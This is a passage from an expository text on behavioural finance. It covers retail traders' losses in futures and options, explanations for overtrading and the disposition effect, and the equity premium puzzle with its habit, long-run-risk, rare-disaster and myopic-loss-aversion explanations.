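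A study of day traders in Brazil covered 19,646 beginners, according to LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?*. Only 1,551 of them lasted for 300 trading days, according to BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job*. Of these, 97 per cent lost money, 1.1 per cent earned more than the minimum wage, and 0.4 per cent, about six people, earned more than a bank teller, who made $54 a day. The most successful trader averaged $310 a day, but with a standard deviation of $2,560, so many days must have ended in heavy losses.

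One defence of the usual assumptions is that people learn with practice. These traders had at least 300 days of practice, with a clear result at the end of each, but the researchers found no sign that they improved. The other 92 per cent, who quit earlier, may have learned from their results that they should stop.

### Options in India

Options have attracted even more small traders than futures. An option gives its buyer the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price up to a certain date. Most options on a share index cost little and expire worthless, but a few pay many times what they cost. The seller collects the price of the option and pays the buyer if it ends up worth something.

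India's market regulator, SEBI, publishes figures on how individuals fare when they trade futures and options on shares. *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) uses records from 15 brokers, who serve about 90 per cent of these traders. In the year to March 2026, 87.7 per cent of them lost money, down from 90.9 per cent a year earlier. Together they lost ₹917 billion (roughly $10 billion), of which 92 per cent came from options.

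Costs of about ₹250 billion made up only around a quarter of this loss, whereas in Taiwan they made up most of it. Most of the money went to the traders on the other side. Before costs, individuals across the whole market lost about ₹720 billion, while firms trading for themselves gained ₹440 billion and foreign investors ₹140 billion. The firms and foreign investors that had used a computer algorithm for at least one trade that year made 99 per cent of the two groups' profits.

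Some people buy options to insure other investments, so a loss on the option is the price of that protection. Insurance cannot explain many of the Indian losses, because 35 per cent of the traders owned no shares or share funds to protect and another 43 per cent owned less than ₹100,000 (about $1,100) worth.

High loss rates are common wherever small investors trade contracts of this kind. Patankar and Rath collected the figures below from regulators and academic studies. Contracts for difference (CFDs) are bets on the change in a price, usually made with borrowed money.

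| Where | What people traded | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Share-index futures, for over 300 days | 97% |
| France | CFDs and currencies | 89% |
| European Union | CFDs | 74–89% |
| United Kingdom | CFDs | about 82% |
| South Korea | Share-index futures | about 75% |
| Australia | CFDs | about 68% |
| United States | Currencies | about 67% |

The studies cover periods from three months to several years, so their percentages are not comparable. But bad luck alone would not produce majorities like these in so many markets.

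A loss does not by itself prove that a trader chose badly, since a good bet can fail. Continuing to trade after repeated losses is a clearer sign. According to TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), which reproduces the regulator's announcement, about 90 per cent of Indian traders who lost money in two consecutive years and carried on lost again in the next. Losing did little to make people leave, since 86 to 89 per cent of those who stopped trading from one quarter to the next had just lost money, compared with about 85 per cent of traders in a typical quarter.

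NISM's *The minds inside a derivatives account* (2026), an article from a training institute that SEBI set up, reports that 88 per cent of people who had lost more than ₹1 million over three years kept trading, and more than 95 per cent of these lost again. The article suggests that big losers stay to avoid admitting the loss. But 88 per cent of people who had won more than ₹1 million also kept trading, compared with about 54 per cent of people with small gains or losses. A simpler explanation is that keen traders bet more, which makes their gains and losses larger, and are also less likely to stop.

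A few people do seem to be good at trading. Among those who traded in all five years to March 2026, 0.5 per cent, or one in 200, made a profit every year. If everyone had a 12 per cent chance of a profitable year and only luck decided the outcome, about one in 40,000 would have done so. Some of the consistent winners were probably option sellers, since they were the only traders whose typical return was positive.

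### Small losses, many trades

American brokers no longer charge commission on share trades, and many of their customers have started trading options. Estimates of their losses conflict. *Option-Implied Signals and Crash Risk* (2026) cites a study by Bryzgalova and colleagues, which found that individuals lost about $2.1 billion on options between November 2019 and June 2021, and another $6.4 billion in trading costs.

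Bogousslavsky and Dmitriy Muravyev studied 5,182 people who recorded their trades in an online journal between 2020 and 2022. In *An Anatomy of Retail Option Trading*, Bogousslavsky describes their losses as relatively small. LeCompte reports in *Actual Retail Option Trading/Returns* that the average option trade lost only 0.8 per cent, although the gap between buying and selling prices is typically 5 to 20 per cent. People who keep a journal are probably more careful than most. Even at 0.8 per cent a trade, someone who put the same money into 50 trades a year would lose about a third of it.

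People may lose more money when trading is cheap. *Animal Spirits on Steroids* (Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares trades that the same Indian investors made through traditional brokers and through low-commission phone apps. The investors traded more on the apps and lost three times as much there. Because the same people used both, worse traders choosing apps can't explain the difference, but people may have saved their riskier bets for the apps.

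### Four explanations

A person with accurate beliefs would know that the average trade loses money after costs. Economists have suggested four main reasons why people trade anyway, and each casts doubt on a different part of the standard account.

| Explanation | Why the person trades | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | They trust their own judgement too much | Accurate beliefs |
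| Attention | They buy whatever they happen to notice | Weighing all the available options |
| Taste for lotteries | They overvalue a small chance of a huge gain | Expected utility |
| Entertainment | They enjoy it | Payoff maximisation only |

Suppose Tom thinks a share trading at £100 is worth £110. He could infer from so many other people's willingness to sell at £100 that they know something he does not. If he is overconfident, he overrates his own information, ignores this warning and buys. Buying maximises his expected utility given what he believes, but his belief is mistaken.

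Attention matters mainly for buying, because an investor can buy any of thousands of shares but usually owns only a few that she could sell. She may never consider a dull company that would suit her. Considering only the shares that catch her eye saves time, but those shares do worse than others. Barber, Lin and Odean (2024), whose results *The Value of Information* summarises, found that among shares individuals trade heavily, holding the ones individuals were buying and betting against the ones they were selling returned −14.8 per cent a year.

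Prospect theory can explain a taste for lotteries. Suppose an option costs £1 and has a 1 per cent chance of paying £80, so that the buyer loses 20p on average. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the 1 per cent chance gets a weight of 4.8 per cent and the £79 profit has a value of about 51. The 99 per cent chance of losing £1 gets a weight of 92.6 per cent, and the loss has a value of −2. The total is 0.048 × 51 − 0.926 × 2, or about 0.6, which is positive, so the person buys.

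Fund companies cater to this taste. *The Costs and Benefits of Leveraged ETFs* (2026) studied funds that multiply the daily movements of a single company's shares. Individuals do an especially large part of the trading in these funds, and the fund companies tend to base them on volatile shares that have recently risen.

Someone who trades for entertainment is maximising utility in the ordinary sense, just as someone who buys a football ticket is. This explanation is most plausible when the sums are small. In India, about three quarters of traders declared an income below ₹500,000 a year, and this group bore 53 per cent of the losses. They lost an average of roughly ₹82,000 each, or at least a sixth of a year's declared income. This figure is approximate because SEBI knew the incomes of only 55 per cent of traders. Some people may want to spend that much on excitement, but it seems unlikely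 that most planned to.

### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that people will trade too much, so trading records alone cannot show which is right. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Taming the Bias Zoo*, therefore asked investors about their motives and compared the answers with their trades. More than 10,000 Chinese investors answered the survey in September 2018, and the Shenzhen Stock Exchange supplied their trading records.

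Investors' answers generally matched their behaviour. For example, people who said they liked to gamble bought more lottery-like shares, and those who expected rising shares to keep rising bought recent winners. The researchers then tested the motives against one another and found two that best predicted how much a person traded. Investors who thought they had better information than others had a monthly turnover up to 24 percentage points higher, and those who liked gambling up to 21 points higher. The extra fees came to 0.7 and 0.6 per cent a year respectively.

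Asking investors which motives they recognised in themselves would have given a different answer. Only 18 per cent claimed better information and 37 per cent a taste for gambling, while over 60 per cent agreed with several other motives that predicted little. The desire for excitement seemed to matter when considered alone, but most of its effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the other motives.

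Liu and colleagues also tested whether people trade too much because they overlook the costs. Half of the investors read an illustrated message explaining how trading costs would reduce their returns, but it didn't change how much they traded. The message should have reduced trading by people who had overlooked the costs, but not by people who were sure of their information or enjoyed gambling.

These results support overconfidence and gambling as explanations for trading, but they leave most of the variation unexplained. A difference of 24 percentage points in monthly turnover is modest when the standard deviation between investors was 123 points. Motives that seemed not to matter may have been hard to measure with one or two questions. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because frequent trading may make investors overconfident.

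In August 2015 SEBI tried to protect small investors by tripling the minimum quantity of index options that anyone could buy. Agarwal and colleagues found that people who had been trading below the new minimum traded less, as the regulator had intended. But they also moved to options that were cheaper, closer to expiry and less likely to pay out, and their returns fell by 1.5 per cent. They still wanted a cheap bet with a large possible payoff, and they accepted worse odds to get it. The researchers acknowledge that lack of money also explains part of the shift, since many small traders could no longer afford the safer options.

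The following May, India's main exchange began selling weekly options on an index of bank shares, which until then had only had monthly options. Trading in the bank options rose sharply, while trading in options on the main index hardly changed. Sixty-eight per cent of the people who traded the weekly options had never traded options on the bank index before. Individuals lost $1.7 billion on the bank options over the next five years. Those who took up options had previously done worse with ordinary shares than those who did not, and had preferred volatile shares. Someone who learned rationally from their results would be more likely to try harder investments after doing well with easier ones.

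Evidence for overconfidence also comes from comparing men and women. In a later study of American brokerage accounts, Barber and Odean found that men traded 45 per cent more than women. Trading lowered men's returns by 2.65 percentage points a year and women's by 1.72. Psychologists have found that men are more overconfident than women about money, which would explain why they trade more. But men and women differ in other ways that could also affect how much they trade.

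Bonaparte, Cooper and Sha (2019), in *Rationalizing Trading Frequency and Returns*, argue that a household can trade more, earn lower returns and still be choosing well. Suppose a woman loses her job, sells shares to pay the rent, and buys again when she finds work. She pays trading costs twice and earns a lower return than a neighbour who never traded, but selling let her pay the rent while she was out of work. Low returns are therefore not proof of irrationality. But this argument cannot explain people who sell one share and buy another within days, let alone the Brazilian traders, whose positions lasted hours.

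### Selling winners and keeping losers

Tom's other habit, selling the share that has risen and keeping the one that has fallen, is the disposition effect. Counting sales is a poor way to measure it. In a rising market most people own more winners than losers, so they would sell more winners even if they picked shares at random. Economists therefore compare two proportions:

- the proportion of gains realised = winners sold ÷ (winners sold + winners kept);
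- the proportion of losses realised = losers sold ÷ (losers sold + losers kept).

An investor shows the disposition effect if she sells a larger share of her winners than of her losers. If she has ten of each and sells three winners and one loser, she has sold 30% of her winners and 10% of her losers. If she instead has 30 winners and ten losers and makes the same sales, she has sold 10% of each and shows no disposition effect, although she sold three times as many winners as losers.

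In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, Odean (1998) studied 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker between 1987 and 1993. On days when investors sold something, they sold 14.8 per cent of the stocks they held at a gain and 9.8 per cent of those they held at a loss, so a stock held at a gain was about one and a half times as likely to be sold.

Taxes make this odd. If Tom pays 20 per cent on his gains and can set losses against them, selling the winner costs him £6 in tax, while selling the loser would save him £6 in tax on another gain. Odean's investors did respond to taxes, but only in December, just before the American tax year ends, when they sold losers at a higher rate than winners.

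Odean also tested whether investors had a more sensible reason for selling winners, such as spreading their risks. An investor whose best share has grown to half of her portfolio might sell part of it and buy something else. To exclude such sales, Odean counted only sales of entire holdings, or only sales after which the investor bought nothing for three weeks. The disposition effect remained in both cases.

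In the year after a sale, the winners that investors had sold did 3.4 percentage points better than the losers they had kept. This contradicts the idea that they sold winners and kept losers because they correctly expected the winners to fall and the losers to recover. For every £1,000 that Tom keeps in a loser instead of a winner, he can expect to be about £34 worse off after a year, before counting the extra tax. This costs him less than heavy trading would, because it applies only to the shares he might have swapped and not to his whole portfolio.

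In a study of all trades on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1995 to 1999, Barber, Lee, Liu and Odean found that 84 per cent of investors sold winners at a faster rate than losers. Overall, investors were about twice as likely to sell a share that had risen as one that had fallen. Mutual funds and foreign investors did not show this tendency. Men and women showed it about equally, according to CXO Advisory's summary, so it seems to have a different source from the overconfidence that makes men trade more. Short sellers, who bet that a share will fall, were just as reluctant to accept losses.

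### Does prospect theory explain it?

Prospect theory seems well suited to explaining the disposition effect, because people who judge outcomes from a reference point avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses. Tom paid £100 for each of his shares. Suppose either one is equally likely to rise or fall by £20 over the next month. The choices below use the earlier value function and leave out probability weights.

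| | Value if he sells now | Value if he keeps it a month |
|---|---|---|
| The share at £130 | 21.4 | 20.9 |
| The share at £70 | −42.7 | −41.8 |

He sells the winner and keeps the loser, but the differences in value between selling and keeping are small. If the winner were equally likely to rise by £21 or fall by £19, keeping it would have a value of 21.5, and he would keep it too. This expected gain of £1 on a £130 share is enough to remove the disposition effect, and people generally buy shares because they expect a gain.

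Nicholas Barberis and Wei Xiong (2009) found that prospect theory often predicts the opposite of the disposition effect. An investor who dislikes losses will buy a share only if it might bring a large gain. Once the share has risen, she can take more risk because her gain would absorb some of any later loss.

They found that the theory works better if people feel a gain or loss only when they sell, which economists call realisation utility. Tom then feels no pain from his fallen share until he sells it, so he puts off selling, and he sells the winner early to enjoy the gain. Such an investor can be a consistent utility maximiser, but he cares about something that doesn't affect his wealth.

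### The missing jump at zero

Researchers can test realisation utility against trading records. If people hate to sell at any loss, however small, they should be much more willing to sell a share they bought at £100 when it trades at £101 than when it trades at £99. Nothing else changes abruptly at £100, since taxes hardly differ between a gain of £1 and a loss of £1, and investors learn little about a company from a £2 movement.

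Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, looked for this jump in American accounts and found almost none. Their largest estimate was about 6 per cent of the usual probability of selling, which would raise a 1 per cent chance of selling a share on a given day to about 1.06 per cent when the share crossed from loss to gain. For shares held for up to a year, a dislike of selling at any loss could explain at most 3.8 per cent of the disposition effect.

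They found instead that people were more likely to sell after a large price movement in either direction. Among shares bought the day before, investors sold 1.57 per cent of those whose price had moved by 5 per cent or less, and 3.03 per cent of those that had moved further. A graph of selling against profit is therefore V-shaped. The V is steeper for gains, so on average people sell more winners than losers, which is the disposition effect.

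Ben-David and Hirshleifer suggest that changing beliefs could produce the V. An investor who buys a share on a hunch has no reason to think again while the price stays still. If the price rises sharply, he may decide that it now reflects his hunch and sell. If it falls sharply, he may decide that the hunch was wrong and sell, or that the share is now a bargain and buy more. As this account predicts, the V was steeper among men and frequent traders. Investors were also more likely to buy more of a share that had fallen than of one that had risen. Buying realises no gain or loss, so something other than a wish to realise gains and avoid realising losses must explain this difference.

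The evidence against realisation utility is strong for the first days after a purchase, when people are more likely to sell a large loser than a small one, but weaker after that. For shares that investors had owned for more than ten days, the chance of selling rose with the size of a gain but did not depend on the size of a loss. A later model by Barberis and Xiong, in which people sell losers only when they need the cash, predicts this pattern. The average household replaces three quarters of its portfolio a year, so it holds a share for well over ten days on average, and most holdings fall in the period where the model fits.

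Another possible cause is a belief that prices reverse, so that shares that have fallen will recover. Ben-David and Hirshleifer find this unsatisfactory, and it doesn't easily explain why investors are quicker to sell a share after a big fall than after a small one. An experiment by Martin Weber and Colin Camerer (1998) also counts against it. They automatically sold all of the participants' shares at the end of each period and let them buy the shares back at no cost. Anyone who expected the losers to recover should have bought them back, but most participants did not, and the disposition effect became much smaller. People seem to find it hard to make the sale themselves, even when they no longer want the share.

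Neither beliefs nor feelings alone explain all of this evidence. Beliefs better explain what active traders do soon after buying, while a reluctance to sell better explains Weber and Camerer's result. Odean's 3.4-point difference should change Tom's mind if he expects the fallen share to recover, but not necessarily if he keeps it because selling would hurt.

The habit may also make investors more overconfident. Tom has sold one share at a profit and none at a loss. If he judges his skill by his sales alone, his record looks perfect, although his two shares together have earned him nothing.

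### How professionals sell

Professional fund managers have more money at stake, more practice and better information than Tom. *Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2023) studied the trades of institutional investors whose portfolios averaged $573 million. LeCompte's *Sloppy Selling of Expert Traders?* summarises an earlier version, which covered 783 portfolios between 2000 and 2016. The shares managers bought did 0.60 per cent better over the next year than the ones they already held. But the shares they sold also did better than the ones they held, by 1.00 per cent.

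The managers would therefore have done better by choosing which shares to sell at random. For a $573 million portfolio that replaces half of its shares in a year, a 1 per cent shortfall on the shares sold comes to almost $3 million.

Managers were especially likely to sell both their best and their worst performers, a V-shaped pattern like the one in the household accounts, so this is not quite the disposition effect. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers give most of their attention to buying. They research a purchase carefully, and when they need money to pay for it they sell whichever holding stands out.

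Managers buy and sell equally often, so lack of practice cannot explain why they buy well and sell badly. The reason may be that they get less feedback on their sales. A share that a manager has bought appears in her results every day, but one that she has sold does not, so she finds out how it performed afterwards only if she checks.

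## Share returns and the utility-maximising investor

Brokers' records show which shares people buy and sell, but we can use market returns to test a more basic decision, how much money people put into shares at all. If everyone maximises expected utility and has accurate beliefs, no shareholder can raise their expected utility by moving a little more money into shares at today's prices. So if shares keep earning much more than their risk justifies, at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

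### The return an investor should demand

An investor who maximises expected utility over her lifetime cares about what she can spend. Shares are risky for her if they do badly when she is already short of money, because an extra pound is worth more to her then. Economists usually write the utility of a year's consumption *C* as *C*^(1 − *A*)/(1 − *A*), where *A* is her risk aversion. If *A* is 2, a 1 per cent rise in consumption makes an extra pound worth about 2 per cent less to her.

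Suppose good and bad years are equally likely. Shares earn 20 percentage points more than safe government debt in good years and 10 points less in bad ones, so they earn 5 points more on average. Her consumption is 1 per cent above normal in good years and 1 per cent below in bad ones. If *A* is 2, moving £100 into shares is worth 0.5 × £20 × 0.98 − 0.5 × £10 × 1.02, or £4.70. The risk takes only 30p off the average gain of £5, so she should buy more shares. As she does, her consumption will rise and fall more with the market, and she should stop when the next purchase no longer pays for its risk. At that point, approximately,

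equity premium = *A* × covariance of consumption growth with the excess return on shares.

The excess return is the return on shares minus the return on safe debt. The covariance measures how much two things move together and equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. In the example it is 0.01 × 0.15, or 0.0015, and multiplying by 2 gives the 30p in every £100. The investor would be content with her present holding only if her risk aversion were 0.05/0.0015, or about 33.

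### The equity premium puzzle

Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, found that American shares earned 7.0 per cent a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978, while short-term, almost riskless debt earned 0.8 per cent, a premium of 6.2 percentage points. Mankiw and Zeldes (1991), in *The consumption of stockholders and nonstockholders*, put these data into the formula. The standard deviation was 3.6 per cent for consumption growth and 16.7 per cent for excess returns, and their correlation was 0.40. Multiplying these three figures gives a covariance of about 0.0024. The required risk aversion is the premium divided by the covariance, 0.062/0.0024, or about 26.

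To show what 26 means, the table gives the certain sum that a person would consider as good as an even chance of having $50,000 or $100,000 to spend this year.

| Risk aversion | Equally good certain sum |
|---|---|
| 1 | $70,711 |
| 3 | $63,246 |
| 10 | $53,991 |
| 20 | $51,858 |
| 30 | $51,209 |

An investor with a risk aversion of 26 would value an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 at about $51,400. She would choose a certain $51,500 over this gamble, although the gamble could leave her at most $1,500 worse off and has an even chance of leaving her $48,500 better off. Hardly anyone is that cautious. Consumption has been steadier since the Second World War, so explaining post-war share returns requires a risk aversion of 89.

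Mehra and Prescott instead asked how large a premium the theory could produce if risk aversion were no higher than 10. They chose that limit because studies of saving, farming and business cycles had mostly put risk aversion between 0 and 2. The largest premium the theory could produce was 0.35 percentage points.

Accepting that people are extremely cautious creates a second problem. In this formula, someone who dislikes risk equally dislikes having her consumption change over time. Since consumption grows, she wants to borrow to consume more now, and only a high interest rate will stop her. Mehra (2003), in a later paper also called *The Equity Premium*, calculated that with a risk aversion of 10, safe debt should pay 12.7 per cent a year. The returns on shares and safe debt both fit the theory if risk aversion is 48 and people value next year's utility at 55 per cent of this year's. Risk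 aversion is 48 here, rather than 26, because Mehra's simplified model makes shares no more volatile than consumption. But with these values, a small change in growth would move interest rates a lot. South Korea grew much faster than the United States throughout the 1980s, yet its real interest rates were not appreciably higher.

### How large is the premium?

The premium depends on the country and period. Most of the figures below come from Mehra, and the one that runs to 2015 comes from Swedroe's *The Cause Of Myopic Loss Aversion*.

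| Country | Period | Average premium (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1802–1998 | 4.1 |
| United States | 1889–2000 | 6.9 |
| United States | 1927–2015 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1947–1999 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 1970–1999 | 3.3 |
| Germany | 1978–1997 | 6.6 |
| France | 1973–1998 | 6.3 |

The 8.5 figure is a simple average of yearly figures. It falls to 6.7 when Swedroe uses compound returns, which are lower because a loss of 50 per cent outweighs a gain of 50 per cent. The premium has also been much smaller in the past. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, cite Jeremy Siegel's finding that American shares earned 5.7 per cent a year between 1802 and 1870, while short-term government bonds earned 5.1 per cent.

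Even ninety years of returns give only an imprecise estimate of the equity premium. In Mehra and Prescott's data, the premium was 18.3 percentage points in the decade to 1958 and 0.8 in the decade to 1978, and the standard error of the long-run average was 1.76 points. The true premium could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 2.7 to 9.7 points. Explaining a premium at the bottom of that range requires a risk aversion of about 11, which is still high.

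Past returns can also be a misleading guide to what investors expect now. When investors begin to accept a lower premium, share prices rise, which increases the measured past premium even though the future one has fallen. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran avoids this problem by working backwards from current prices and forecasts of what companies will pay out. At the start of 2025 he estimated the American premium over ten-year government bonds at about 4.3 percentage points. Given the long-run covariance, a premium of that size would require a risk aversion of about 18.

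### People who own no shares

The formula applies only to people who own shares, but the usual test uses everyone's consumption. In the survey that Mankiw and Zeldes studied, 72 per cent of American families owned no shares in 1984. Spending on food moved with the market almost three times as much among families with at least $10,000 in shares as among all families. Using these shareholders' consumption cut the required risk aversion from 100 to 35. If the same ratio had held since 1890, a risk aversion of 6 would have been enough.

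The evidence for this reply is thin: 13 annual growth rates for food spending alone, with families classified throughout by what they owned in 1984. The reply also leaves open why the other families own no shares. If a woman's consumption doesn't move with the market, the formula implies that she needs no premium to buy her first few shares. A family with no savings cannot buy any, and the trouble of learning about shares may put off a family with little to invest. But more than half of the families with over $100,000 in other liquid assets also owned no shares.

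### Habits

*By Force of Habit* (Campbell and Cochrane, 1999) keeps everyone in the model but makes utility depend on how far a person's consumption exceeds a habit, which adjusts slowly to what everyone else has been consuming. Suppose someone consumes £100 and her habit is £94.30. Only the remaining £5.70 gives her utility, so a 2 per cent cut in her consumption removes more than a third of that surplus. A modest aversion of 2 to changes in the surplus therefore acts like an aversion of 2/0.057, or 35, to changes in consumption.

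The investor in Campbell and Cochrane's model fears shares because they fall in recessions, when her consumption is closest to the level she is used to. The model produces an average premium of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 6.7 in the post-war data, and a standard deviation of 15.2 per cent, compared with 15.7. Campbell and Cochrane chose one parameter to match the ratio of the premium to the standard deviation, but not the size of either. Their model also keeps the interest rate low and constant.

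Campbell and Cochrane concede that people in their model are very averse to gambles with their own wealth, with risk aversion usually about 80 and never below 60. They argue that survey questions involve bets far outside ordinary experience, and that no model of identical people with low risk aversion had matched the data over both short and long periods. They add that the model's cautious average investor could represent a population of less cautious people who cannot insure themselves against losing their jobs. Mehra doubts that real investors' risk aversion swings as much as the model requires.

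### Slow changes in growth

In Bansal and Yaron (2004), *Risks for the Long Run*, investors worry about the economy's future growth. Expected growth drifts up and down so slowly that half of any change remains after almost three years. Bad news about growth barely affects this year's consumption, but it lowers expected consumption for years ahead, and share prices fall immediately. Investors therefore demand a large premium for holding shares, and a risk aversion of 10 is enough to produce it.

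Bansal and Yaron also use separate numbers for how much people dislike risk and how willing they are to accept uneven consumption over time, which removes the problem of high interest rates. Their investor has consistent preferences, but she would follow expected utility over lifetime consumption only if one number were the inverse of the other, and in this model it isn't.

The weakness is that statisticians can barely detect small, slow changes in growth in records of ordinary length. The model works only if investors respond correctly to changes that economists struggle to measure. Bansal, Gallant and Tauchen (2007) fitted this model and the habit model to the same data and found that they fit equally well, so we cannot tell from market data alone whether investors fear recessions or slow growth.

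### Rare disasters

Thomas Rietz suggested in 1988 that investors fear an economic collapse too rare to appear in most records. Benartzi and Thaler objected that the American data already include the crash of 1929, so the feared event would have to be much worse. They added that it would have to hurt shares but not bonds.

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, answered the first point by counting disasters in 35 countries. Output per person fell by between 15 and 64 per cent on 60 occasions, mostly in the world wars and the Great Depression, so the chance that a country would enter a disaster was 1.7 per cent a year. The largest falls matter most because, with a risk aversion of 4, an extra pound is worth about four times as much as usual after the average fall of 29 per cent, and 60 times as much after a fall of 64 per cent.

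If shares lose the same fraction as output and safe debt keeps its value, the ten falls in output of 45 per cent or more would alone justify a premium of about 4.9 percentage points. Germany's and Greece's collapses around the Second World War account for 2.1 of those points, so the explanation depends heavily on a few extreme cases.

Debt does not always keep its value in a disaster. American shares lost 16.5 per cent a year after inflation between 1929 and 1932 while government bills gained 9.3 per cent, as the theory requires. But French bills lost 9.3 per cent a year during the First World War, more than French shares, which lost 5.7 per cent. Mehra adds that real interest rates should have risen as the fear of another depression or a nuclear war faded, but they did not. Barro and Ursua (2011) used longer records in *Rare Macroeconomic Disasters* and again matched the average premium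 with reasonable risk aversion.

### Looking too often

Benartzi and Thaler abandoned expected utility. They started from a bet that Paul Samuelson offered a colleague, with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused a single bet but said he would accept 100 of them. Samuelson proved that these two answers violate expected utility if the colleague would also refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the 100 bets.

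Loss aversion can explain both answers. Suppose he counts each dollar lost as 2.5 dollars, so that a $100 loss counts as $250. One bet is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 250, or −25. Two bets, judged only by their combined result, are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 500, or +25, so he should accept them as long as he doesn't watch the result of each one.

The same reasoning applies to shares. If yearly excess returns follow a bell curve with Mehra and Prescott's average and spread, the average gain is 1.3 times the average loss over a month, 2.5 times over a year and about 20 times over ten years. (Each average counts periods without a gain, or without a loss, as zero.) Someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains would reject shares if she judged them monthly and buy them if she judged them yearly. Benartzi and Thaler call loss aversion combined with frequent checking myopic loss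 aversion. Using published estimates of prospect theory, they found that investors who judged their investments about once a year would be indifferent between shares and bonds, and would put roughly half of their money in each.

It is plausible that investors evaluate their portfolios once a year, since they get annual statements and file annual tax returns. But Benartzi and Thaler inferred that period from the equity premium, so the premium cannot also be evidence for it. Experiments provide separate evidence, because people who receive less frequent feedback generally invest 30 to 80 per cent more in the risky option. If the theory is right, avoiding shares because of short-term losses is costly for people saving for retirement. Thomas MaCurdy and John Shoven found no 40-year American career in which a worker who saved in bonds ended up with more than one who saved in shares.

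### Excess volatility

The puzzle so far concerns the average return on shares, but share prices also move more than seems reasonable. If investors always require the same return, a share's price should be their best forecast of its future dividends, discounted at that return. A good forecast varies less than what it predicts. If a coin toss pays £100 or nothing, the winnings vary but the best forecast is always £50. In 1981 Robert Shiller compared a century of American share prices with the dividends that companies later paid. Prices varied five to 13 times too much to be good forecasts of those dividends.

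Critics replied that his test assumed dividends fluctuate around a steady trend, when they may wander without returning to one. Later researchers avoided this assumption by studying the ratio of prices to dividends. According to Campbell and Cochrane's summary of this work, the ratio rises in booms and falls in recessions, and changes in expected dividends or interest rates cannot explain these movements.

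Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the idea that share prices reflect all available information, argued instead that the return investors require may change. Suppose a share will pay £4 next year, its dividend will grow by 2 per cent a year, and investors require 6 per cent. The price is 4/(0.06 − 0.02), or £100. If a recession makes investors more cautious and they require 7 per cent, the price drops to £80, even though forecast dividends are the same and nobody has made a mistake. Required returns change in this way in Campbell and Cochrane's habit model, and its price-dividend ratio varies about as much as the real one. Barro and Ursua can also explain volatile prices, by letting the probability of disaster and the long-run growth rate change.

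### The joint hypothesis problem

The drop from £100 to £80 could also come from a panic, in which investors wrongly expect dividends to shrink. In both cases the price falls and later returns are unusually high, so prices and returns alone cannot show which happened. Fama called this the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of whether investors' beliefs are accurate also tests the assumed model of how risk is rewarded, so if the test fails, either the beliefs or the model could be wrong.

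If share prices are high because investors require a low return, investors surveyed at those times should say they expect a low return. In 2014 Robin Greenwood and Andrei Shleifer compared six American surveys of investors' expectations, covering 1963 to 2011, and found that they agreed closely. Investors expected high returns when prices were already high and the market had recently risen, whereas models with varying required returns predict low expected returns at those times. Investors also put more money into share funds when they were optimistic.

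Klaus Adam, Dmitry Matveev and Stefan Nagel tested in 2021 whether cautious people with accurate beliefs report pessimistic figures that already allow for risk. They found that such an adjustment could not explain the answers. Stefano Giglio and colleagues tested whether people act on what they say by comparing the answers of clients of the fund company Vanguard with their accounts. Clients who expected higher returns did own more shares, but each extra percentage point of expected return went with only 0.7 percentage points more of their money in shares, far less than standard models predict.

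Magnus Dahlquist and Markus Ibert found that large asset managers, by contrast, expect a higher premium when shares are cheap, as Fama's account requires. The mistaken pattern therefore appears mainly among households and the other groups in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys.

### Which assumption fails

The size of the premium does not by itself rule out expected utility over lifetime consumption. The two are incompatible if everyone has ordinary risk aversion, owns shares and faces only the risks seen in the American record, but Barro's investor keeps all four of the standard assumptions and still demands a large premium. Myopic loss aversion seems to me to explain more naturally why some savers avoid shares for decades, and it fits the experiments on feedback, but the premium alone cannot establish it.

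The surveys provide stronger evidence against the assumption that investors have accurate beliefs. Models based on habits, slow growth or disasters can each explain why prices swing, but in all three, investors know that expensive shares will probably earn less. Many real investors believe the opposite. None of this evidence shows that investors act inconsistently, since people can act consistently on mistaken beliefs. The surveys also don't establish what moves prices, because asset managers with more accurate beliefs may be willing to trade against the optimists.

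## Do markets correct individual mistakes?

Most active traders lose money, and many households expect high returns just when shares are expensive. Defenders of the standard theory can accept this and still use the theory to predict prices if they think individual mistakes disappear when many people trade with one another. Economists have given several arguments for this, but the assumptions behind them fit a market for tea much better than a market for shares.

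### The billiard player

In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by whether it predicts well enough for its purpose, even if its assumptions describe people badly. An expert billiard player doesn't calculate angles, but we can predict his shots by assuming that he does. Friedman applied the same reasoning to businesses. A shopkeeper may set her prices by habit, but if the habit loses money she will have to close, so the shops that survive will tend to look as if they had maximised their profits.

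Friedman's billiards example depends on the player being an expert who has taken thousands of shots and seen at once where each ball went. A person saving for retirement makes a few large decisions and learns the results decades later. Friedman allowed for such limits in discussing the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance and so works for a heavy ball but not for a feather. Anyone defending utility maximisation therefore has to specify where it works. Under the "as if" argument, a theory can have unrealistic assumptions, but that does not excuse failed predictions, such as the prediction that investors will sell their losers first to save tax.

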